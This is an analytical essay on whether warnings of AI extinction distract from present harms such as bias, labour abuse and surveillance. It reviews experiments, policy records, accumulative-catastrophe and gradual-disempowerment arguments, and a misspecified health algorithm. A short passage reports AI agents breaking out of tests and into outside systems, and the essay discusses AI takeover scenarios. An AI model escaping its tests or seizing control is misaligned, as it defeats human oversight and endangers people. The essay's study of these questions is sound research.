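Someone can value research on AI catastrophe and still think that public talk of extinction does harm. Legislators, journalists and funders have limited time, and a hearing about superintelligence might replace one about biased software or unpaid data workers. Timnit Gebru made a similar argument in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for work on the harms of AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

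The distraction argument makes a claim about cause and effect, which is separate from how dangerous AI is. Talk of extinction could reduce attention to present harms or leave it unchanged, whether or not the danger is real. Proof of distraction would not be enough to show that people should stop talking about extinction, because whether the distraction is bad depends on whether the danger is real.

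### Two premises and four effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from articles, blog posts and interviews so that they could check it step by step. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.) In their version, the first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

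1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one, and Swoboda and colleagues question both. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

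Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success may explain this better than talk of extinction does, by both attracting investors and making more people worry about where AI was heading. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down risks. Many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction also had no stake in an AI company.

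They found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Their main legislative example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

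The tobacco comparison shows that executives can dominate policy without talk of extinction, but such talk might still add to their influence by making them look like the only people who understand the danger. Pichai was responding to an embarrassment that every user could see, and a company may behave differently when only its contractors' workers know about a harm. The Newsom example is stronger than either, because he had both kinds of bill to consider and chose the ones about present harms. A year later he signed one law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots, so acting on one subject evidently did not stop him from acting on the other.

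Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that the amount of attention is not always fixed. Someone who starts to worry about a very large risk may look into many ways it could happen, including some that begin with today's systems.

They concede some trade-offs. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, though they would probably lobby for it anyway. Companies could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current problems. A law that applied only once models reached some future capability would not cover today's models. People with different fears may also want different technical work. Someone worried about discrimination might pay to remove biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it.

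As written, the first premise is false if even one of the four effects is missing. A defender of the argument could claim much less, for example that one of these effects has drawn one institution's attention away from one group of victims. Refuting this weaker claim requires evidence about how particular people and institutions behave.

### What frightening headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, recording their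 hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they could not later pick the results that suited them.

In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

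Participants in Study 1 then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P-value accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made.

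| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
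| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1 they also made people rate it as more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from present harms. In Study 3 that rise was smaller and could be due to chance.

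In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which is awkward for the paper's argument. The adjusted P-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but a result at 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one at 0.049. The effect is also plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

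Study 3 repeated the question with more people, each of whom rated every statement instead of one from each category. This time the impact rating rose slightly. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Study 3 included no Britons, so it cannot show whether British and American readers react differently.

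In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is strange if they took the question literally, and it suggests that some of the ratings reflect general unease about AI more than a comparison of outcomes.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, and their experiments are the best evidence on individual opinion. But they measured what people thought after a few minutes of reading, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. People can also give every harm the top score on a rating scale, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them.

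### Which warnings move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions displayed four messages at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. The survey did not measure how worried people were.

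Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist that made a patient doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme.

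Trippenbach and colleagues want strict rules to prevent extinction, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will best build public support. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the summits that followed. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. If they are right, campaigners against extinction have a practical reason to draw attention to present harms.

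However, the test can't show whether one kind of message weakens another, because its design means that one message can only score higher if another scores lower. Outside the survey, a frightening story about AI might take attention from sport or the economy rather than from other AI harms. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in Gallup's polls only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. With a share that small, there is plenty of room for interest in every kind of AI harm to grow at the same time.

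### What institutions did after the warnings of 2023

The AI researcher Blake Richards has described how talk of extinction could distract politicians even if it doesn't distract the public. In his account, a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few, and extinction will certainly be one of them, taking a place that might have gone to a warning about biased mortgage software. This is plausible, and surveys of the public cannot test it.

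Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He separates the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thinks neither has turned out as critics feared. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics communities, though reluctant to work together, have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order.

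At the end of 2023, Grunewald made an early attempt to measure how talk of extinction had affected institutions, and Swoboda and colleagues use this analysis for part of their case. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety community than to its critics. The analysis covers only the months after the pause letter and the statement on extinction, so it is now best read as a record of that period.

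Part of the study looked at Google searches since January 2022. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

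Treating these figures as cause and effect requires a strong assumption. Grunewald's model allowed for general interest in AI, which could drive both kinds of search, but assumed that nothing else affected both. A single popular television interview about both bias and extinction would violate that assumption. The search term "copyright" also covers far more than AI. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak.

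The grants are easier to interpret. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. Per year, the League's new grant was almost four times as large as its previous one, and the Institute's was about two thirds larger. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so Ford may have decided on these before the warnings. An organisation can also receive more money while its share of all AI funding falls.

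The evidence on policy was mixed. Biden's order covered present harms, and members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that attention to extinction was crowding out other concerns. The organisers had said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with problems such as bias. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments and processes do deal with such problems.

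President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. Someone who looked only at the bias provisions might have mistakenly blamed their loss on concern about dangerous models.

### Three shifts and their causes

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that governments neglected present harms. They describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative dangers that, in their view, dominated the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large economies discussed rules for advanced AI. To help close this gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. A substantial share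 of the papers concerned bias and discrimination.

The review shows that researchers had plenty to tell governments about present harms by 2023. To establish a gap between this research and governments' attention, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would also have to measure what governments focused on, for instance by counting how much of each summit document concerned each kind of harm, but their method includes no such count. The size of the literature also cannot show whether the warnings of 2023 drew researchers away from present harms, because the review's database search ended that July and most papers take months to write.

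Even a carefully measured gap in attention would not show what caused it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, as bias is, and they gained attention from the change, so this is not a clear case of severe risks displacing present harms.

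The timing suggests another cause. Ministers presented the new name as part of their plan for economic growth. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed worries about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. Britain wanted good relations with an American government that disliked talk of both "bias" and "safety". The timing does not prove what ministers were thinking, but fear of extinction is unlikely to have led them to remove "safety" from the institute's name.

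A more recent version of Gebru's criticism fits the British case better and does not require any mention of extinction. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security does not help society. Doing so draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of corporate power, and it can remove decisions about AI from public debate.

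The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act, strengthened one protection against present harms and delayed others. It bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December. The National Law Review reported that the amendment also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. These systems include software used in hiring and lending, so the duties are among the Act's main protections against discrimination. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had already become subject to duties in August 2025, including a duty to assess large-scale risks.

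The delay and the ban both have adequate explanations that do not involve extinction, so these dates alone don't show that Europe put severe risks first. The Commission said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for relief from the cost. The ban followed a public outcry in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Officials preoccupied with advanced AI may still have defended the high-risk rules less strongly, but a critic would need interviews or records of the negotiations to show it.

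### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

A better test case came in September 2026, when a warning about extinction suddenly reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which models are trained on vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that he said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed that the danger was real. A few days later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies were moving dangerously fast.

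Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of tests and into outside computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, said these hacks had drawn only a few headlines and orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's warning. They did not publish a count, but others also noticed how far his warning spread.

They explain the difference partly by what makes news. Hacks are reported every day, and these had done no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is frightening and easy to grasp, and many safety researchers were eager to talk to journalists once they had an event to talk about. The public also learned that executives who thought AI might kill everyone were continuing to build it. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that fear is the simplest story to sell.

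None of this shows that Coxon's warning took attention away from the hacks. The hacks came first, so coverage of the warning could not have displaced the coverage they failed to get earlier. Lambert thinks the hacks helped Coxon to be heard. Many people had given similar warnings for years with little effect outside their own community, but the summer's incidents and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had convinced more people that AI might matter to them. Coxon's resignation also gave journalists a reason to return to the hacks. LBC's report on his post, *'They're gambling with our lives'*, described the Hugging Face breach and how OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki.

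The effect on other kinds of harm is harder to judge. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), an interview broadcast five days after the resignation, Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton warned that talk of speculative future risks could obscure what AI was already doing. When the presenter asked what those harms were, Dekeyser said that data centres were leaving some people without clean water and raising others' bills. The presenter then turned to bioweapons. The harms from data centres therefore got some national airtime they might not otherwise have had, but only as a small part of an interview about human extinction.

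In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded Adaption, named misinformation and AI agents with access to bank accounts as serious risks, and asked why the discussion centred on a single future event instead of on evidence. Researchers could test whether such interviews make up for the attention that extinction attracts by counting stories about wages, bias and data centres before and after 8 September, and comparing the change with coverage of other technologies.

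Critics also revived the claim that warnings of extinction serve the companies' interests. Dekeyser told NPR that the warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which helps companies that need immense investment. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. Such a stunt would have been risky, because Anthropic was preparing to go public and the warnings increased the pressure for a slowdown. The industry also had no single interest in spreading fear. According to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's proposal for an industry-wide slowdown, regulation and independent monitoring. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, rejected Coxon's comments as untrue.

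Gebru's point about liability is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on anyone being insincere. An executive can honestly fear extinction and still prefer new rules that the company helps write over lawsuits under existing laws. Hooker raised a related objection that the proposed slowdown would let a few large companies set the pace for everyone else and make access to AI less equal.

The eight attorneys general suing OpenAI over ChatGPT filed their cases under existing law five weeks after Coxon resigned. Lawyers usually spend months preparing such cases, so work on these probably began well before the resignation. The alarm about extinction did not stop that work, but it is too early to know whether it kept anyone from starting a new case.

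## Could present harms build up into a lasting catastrophe?

In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about advanced AI, told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". But if present harms can build up into a lasting catastrophe, the harms Gebru studies could help cause the one Hinton fears, and his contrast is partly mistaken.

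The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed this idea furthest, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event with a single main cause, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some further event causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. The collapse could still be sudden, even though its causes would go back decades.

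### From a disturbance to a threshold

Kasirzadeh breaks the path to catastrophe into four steps using systems analysis, a method for studying how the parts of a system affect one another.

1. **Disturbance.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. **Spread.** Other systems depend on that model, so they fail or pass on its mistakes.
3. **Amplification.** Other systems build on the flawed output, or the error returns to its source and grows each time round.
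4. **Threshold.** Strain builds up until the whole system abruptly changes state, as a glass shatters under rising pressure.

AI systems can amplify harms even when none of them is faulty. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a group of AI agents can behave unsafely even when each agent is safe on its own.

The decisive path follows the same steps, but the harm comes from one source, reaches almost every part of society, and nothing counteracts it. On the accumulative path, harm comes from many sources, each affecting only some institutions, and gradually weakens society's ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond by increasing it further.

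Engineers have seen the first three steps in real networks. In 2003, local faults grew into blackouts across large parts of North America and Europe, but the power came back within days. Cascades like these are evidence that a failure can spread a long way, but not that the damage would last.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people trust one another too little to restore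 order, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, but Kasirzadeh supports parts of it with real cases. The table lists these cases alongside newer evidence on chatbots from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) and the employment studies described earlier.

| Link | What has already happened | What the scenario requires |
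|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Some people acted on conspiracy theories that a chatbot had endorsed | Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible |
| Insecurity | Researchers used drug-discovery software to explore compounds resembling the nerve agent VX | Small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens |
| Surveillance, distrust and lost rights | Greece and Poland saw spyware used against politicians or activists | AI surveillance almost everywhere |
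| Economy | Hiring or employment of young people weakened in some exposed occupations | Nearly 40% of old jobs disappear |
| Trigger | Blackouts spread across whole regions | A simultaneous attack on three continents |
| Failed recovery | No modern example | Civilisation never recovers |

Some evidence supports the early links, though less than the scenario requires. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases of several kinds seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured *potential* harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. Chatbots have badly misled some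 people, but that is a much smaller harm than a breakdown of public debate.

The work on nerve agents shows that software can help someone design a poison. Making the poison still takes materials and skill, and it does not spread from person to person as a pathogen does. The spyware cases are good evidence that democracies abuse surveillance, but breaking into a chosen politician's phone does not require AI. Kasirzadeh also cites research on people who censor themselves because they fear surveillance. That research was qualitative and covered Uganda and Zimbabwe, so it can explain how fear silences people but cannot show how common self-censorship is worldwide.

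The scenario's trigger, an attack on three continents at once, is a weaker point. On the accumulative hypothesis, a modest disturbance should be enough to cause a catastrophe once resilience has worn away, but an attack this large might be disastrous even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore shows little about how much the earlier harms contributed.

The last link has the least support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat failed recovery as a separate step that needs its own evidence, since people live in many different places and some could adapt even after a global disaster. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic showed how fast disruption can spread, but world output had passed its 2019 level by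 the end of 2021. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include accumulative harms among the dangers of AI, but cite an analysis that found unrecoverable collapse possible though extremely unlikely.

A chain of plausible steps can also be improbable as a whole. If each of the six steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 1.6%. Other routes to collapse would make the total probability higher. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build and test models of how such harms interact, but sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That may be right, since nobody has tested the decisive path either, but both paths could be unlikely.

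### A small model of resilience

A better model would have to measure how quickly harms reduce a society's resilience and how quickly it recovers, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and a shock is fatal if it equals or exceeds the remaining resilience. Each year harms remove 6 points and recovery restores 4, so resilience falls by 2. After 25 years it is 50, and a shock of 50 would be fatal, although the society would have survived the same shock at the start.

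The number of years until a given shock becomes fatal is (100 − shock) ÷ (yearly harm − yearly recovery). In the next table, yearly harm is 6, the shock is 50, and only yearly recovery varies.

| Points recovered each year | Years until a shock of 50 is fatal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 |
| 5.5 | 100 |
| 6 | Never |

The harms are equally bad in every row, so we could not predict from even a complete list of them whether the society was heading for collapse. That depends on the gap between harm and recovery. Cutting the harm from 6 to 5 delays collapse by the same amount as raising recovery from 4 to 5. But researchers have catalogued AI's harms at length and have much less evidence on how well societies recover from them, so research should focus on the recovery rate.

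AI might change the recovery rate as well as add to the harms. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes "capability debt", which a firm builds up when it uses AI to maintain its output while losing the skilled staff, reviewers and apprentices it needs for reliable work. Similarly, an expert on food and water interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025) said that farmers who rely too heavily on one technology have fewer alternatives if it fails. Suppose recovery starts at 6 points a year, matching the harms, but then falls by 0.2 each year. The society looks stable at first, but its resilience drops below 50 in the 23rd year, sooner than in the society that lost 2 points a year from the beginning.

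Recovery could also speed up as people notice the damage. Suppose recovery is 4 when resilience is at 100, and rises by 0.1 for every point lost. Resilience then levels off at 80, where recovery matches the harms. A shock of 50 never becomes fatal, whereas the earlier society, which started with the same numbers, was in mortal danger after 25 years.

Real societies have several kinds of resilience that can't be combined into a single score. A hospital's backup generator, for example, doesn't make up for a loss of trust in elections. But researchers could measure how long hospitals take to reopen after a cyberattack, or how long displaced workers take to find comparable jobs, and check whether these times are getting longer. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) takes an existing framework for assessing how well societies can cope with advanced AI and extends it to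 cover AI agents.

Slow damage is hard to detect, however. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that there is often no single event to investigate, and that researchers must decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline. Causes are also hard to separate, as in the lawsuits over ChatGPT, since a person may be using a chatbot because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues want researchers to follow people over time instead of judging chatbot answers one by one. They stress that repeated use can also help people, and that a later correction can weaken a harmful pattern.

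### Making other dangers worse

Present harms could contribute to a catastrophe without causing a collapse themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. It might not end humanity, but it could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones.

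Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that AI systems already existing in 2022 could contribute to a lasting catastrophe. Rivalry over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers and lead developers to neglect safety when building more advanced systems. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods about vaccines could make people less willing to cooperate in the next pandemic. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

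By their count, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance affects only one. They call conclusions drawn from such counts "speculative at best", because a count doesn't measure how strong each effect is. For example, they cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That does contribute to climate change, but the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. By contrast, if rivalry over AI raised the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century by just a tenth from Ord's estimate of 5%, it would add half a percentage point to the danger, though nobody has measured whether it does.

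This version of continuity of cause is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's scenario. Its supporters need to show only that AI makes some other disaster more likely, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and researchers have studied both for decades. But it leaves out some present problems, such as the unpaid wages of data workers, and puts rivalry between the United States and China near the top.

### Losing influence without a collapse

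*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which the economy might keep growing and basic services might keep running. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. We influence these institutions deliberately when we vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being hard to replace. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and it gives people money to spend on what they want. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, and its soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it destroys its own support.

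If AI does this work instead, institutions could continue without most of us. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. This could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could become permanent because people would lose their means of resisting along with their influence. For example, they could not use a strike to put pressure on a company that has no human workers.

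One remedy is to tax AI companies and share the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a version of this, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, redistribute wealth and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would leave citizens dependent on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Their closest precedent is the "rentier state", which lives largely on revenue such as oil money and can be less responsive to its citizens. Norway is an important exception, a democracy with large oil revenues, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This is a reason to secure people's political rights before AI revenue replaces their taxes.

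According to *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, some researchers readily discuss the economic part of the argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. A remedy that works in one area may fail if people are also losing influence in the others.

So far there is little direct evidence of this process. The labour studies found no general fall in employment. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the disempowerment paper, found people asking Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sending them word for word. Some later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Users also gave higher than average ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users could make the problem worse. But someone who regrets a message can write the next one without help, and Sharma and colleagues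 accept that the loss of influence Kulveit describes would be far more permanent and would affect whole institutions.

The resilience model could miss this kind of catastrophe. A society run by AI might repair its power grid within minutes and still give people no way to change how it is governed. Researchers would need to measure both how fast services recover and whether people can regain control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

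Losing relative power need not be a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that people generally do not think this was bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in an economy where their descendants could still find work.

### Will societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe feedback that worsens the damage but leave out feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Countries also differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. For example, the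 European Union's stronger social protections might help it absorb job losses that would cause serious unrest elsewhere.

This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, although Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why protest might fail. In terms of the resilience model, Jedlička is arguing that recovery rises as damage becomes visible. History only partly supports this, because resistance does not guarantee recovery. The machine-breakers, for example, did not stop mechanisation. Resistance can also become a shock itself. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives, and that the outcome would be hard to predict.

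Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped the traps their technologies created, but this does not mean they will escape the next one, especially if it involves machines more capable than people.

Kulveit's argument is a reason to think AI might be different. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts and could not easily get them elsewhere. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less. Past adaptation is therefore good evidence about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about an economy that barely needs human labour. Jedlička observes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be well placed to organise. If so, they should negotiate lasting protections while employers still need their labour.

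### Injustices that lead to no catastrophe

Many serious harms have no plausible path to collapse. An outsourcing firm could cheat its data workers for decades without weakening the power grid or reducing humanity's control over its future. Slave societies lasted for centuries, and their stability prolonged the injustice. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and chose ones that could have wide effects. So a causal link between some present harms and catastrophe cannot justify giving priority to present harms as a group. A researcher who chose topics only on the basis of that link might study grid security and arms races and ignore wage theft.

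A defender could reply that injustice does its damage indirectly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a good response to a pandemic depends on public trust, because people have to accept quarantines and vaccines. People treated unfairly by an algorithm may trust the authorities less. Researchers could test this by checking whether neighbourhoods wrongly singled out by police software were later less willing to follow public health advice. But they would need to test each kind of harm separately, and some would probably have no such effect.

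There is also a moral objection. Someone who cares about present harms only because they could lead to extinction has misunderstood why they matter. An employer who withholds wages, for example, owes them whether or not civilisation is at risk.

Supporters of continuity of cause can accept this. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI's contribution to existential risk comes "over and above" the harm it does to society now. A present harm can therefore matter both in itself and because it adds to existential risk, and the second reason may persuade a funder who cares mainly about the distant future. The danger is that the funder will count only that reason. If wage theft contributes nothing to existential risk, such a funder would rank a slightly faster repair of the power grid above ending any amount of wage theft.

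## Are today's failures early forms of the ones feared later?

American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients with complex health needs should get extra help. The algorithm affected millions of people and gave each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

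The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its designers treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one costs $12,000 a year and the other $8,000 because the second struggles to get appointments. The algorithm would rank the first patient as needier, and predicting cost more accurately would not fix this.

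This is a case of both racial bias and a wrongly specified goal. The designers wanted to find sick people but built a system that found people whose medical care was expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that convenient stand-ins like this, which seem to work well, can cause bias in many other settings. Many AI safety researchers fear the same gap between what people want and what a system pursues, in systems that can do far more damage. If the two failures share a mechanism, someone who studies hospital software may learn something about loss of control.

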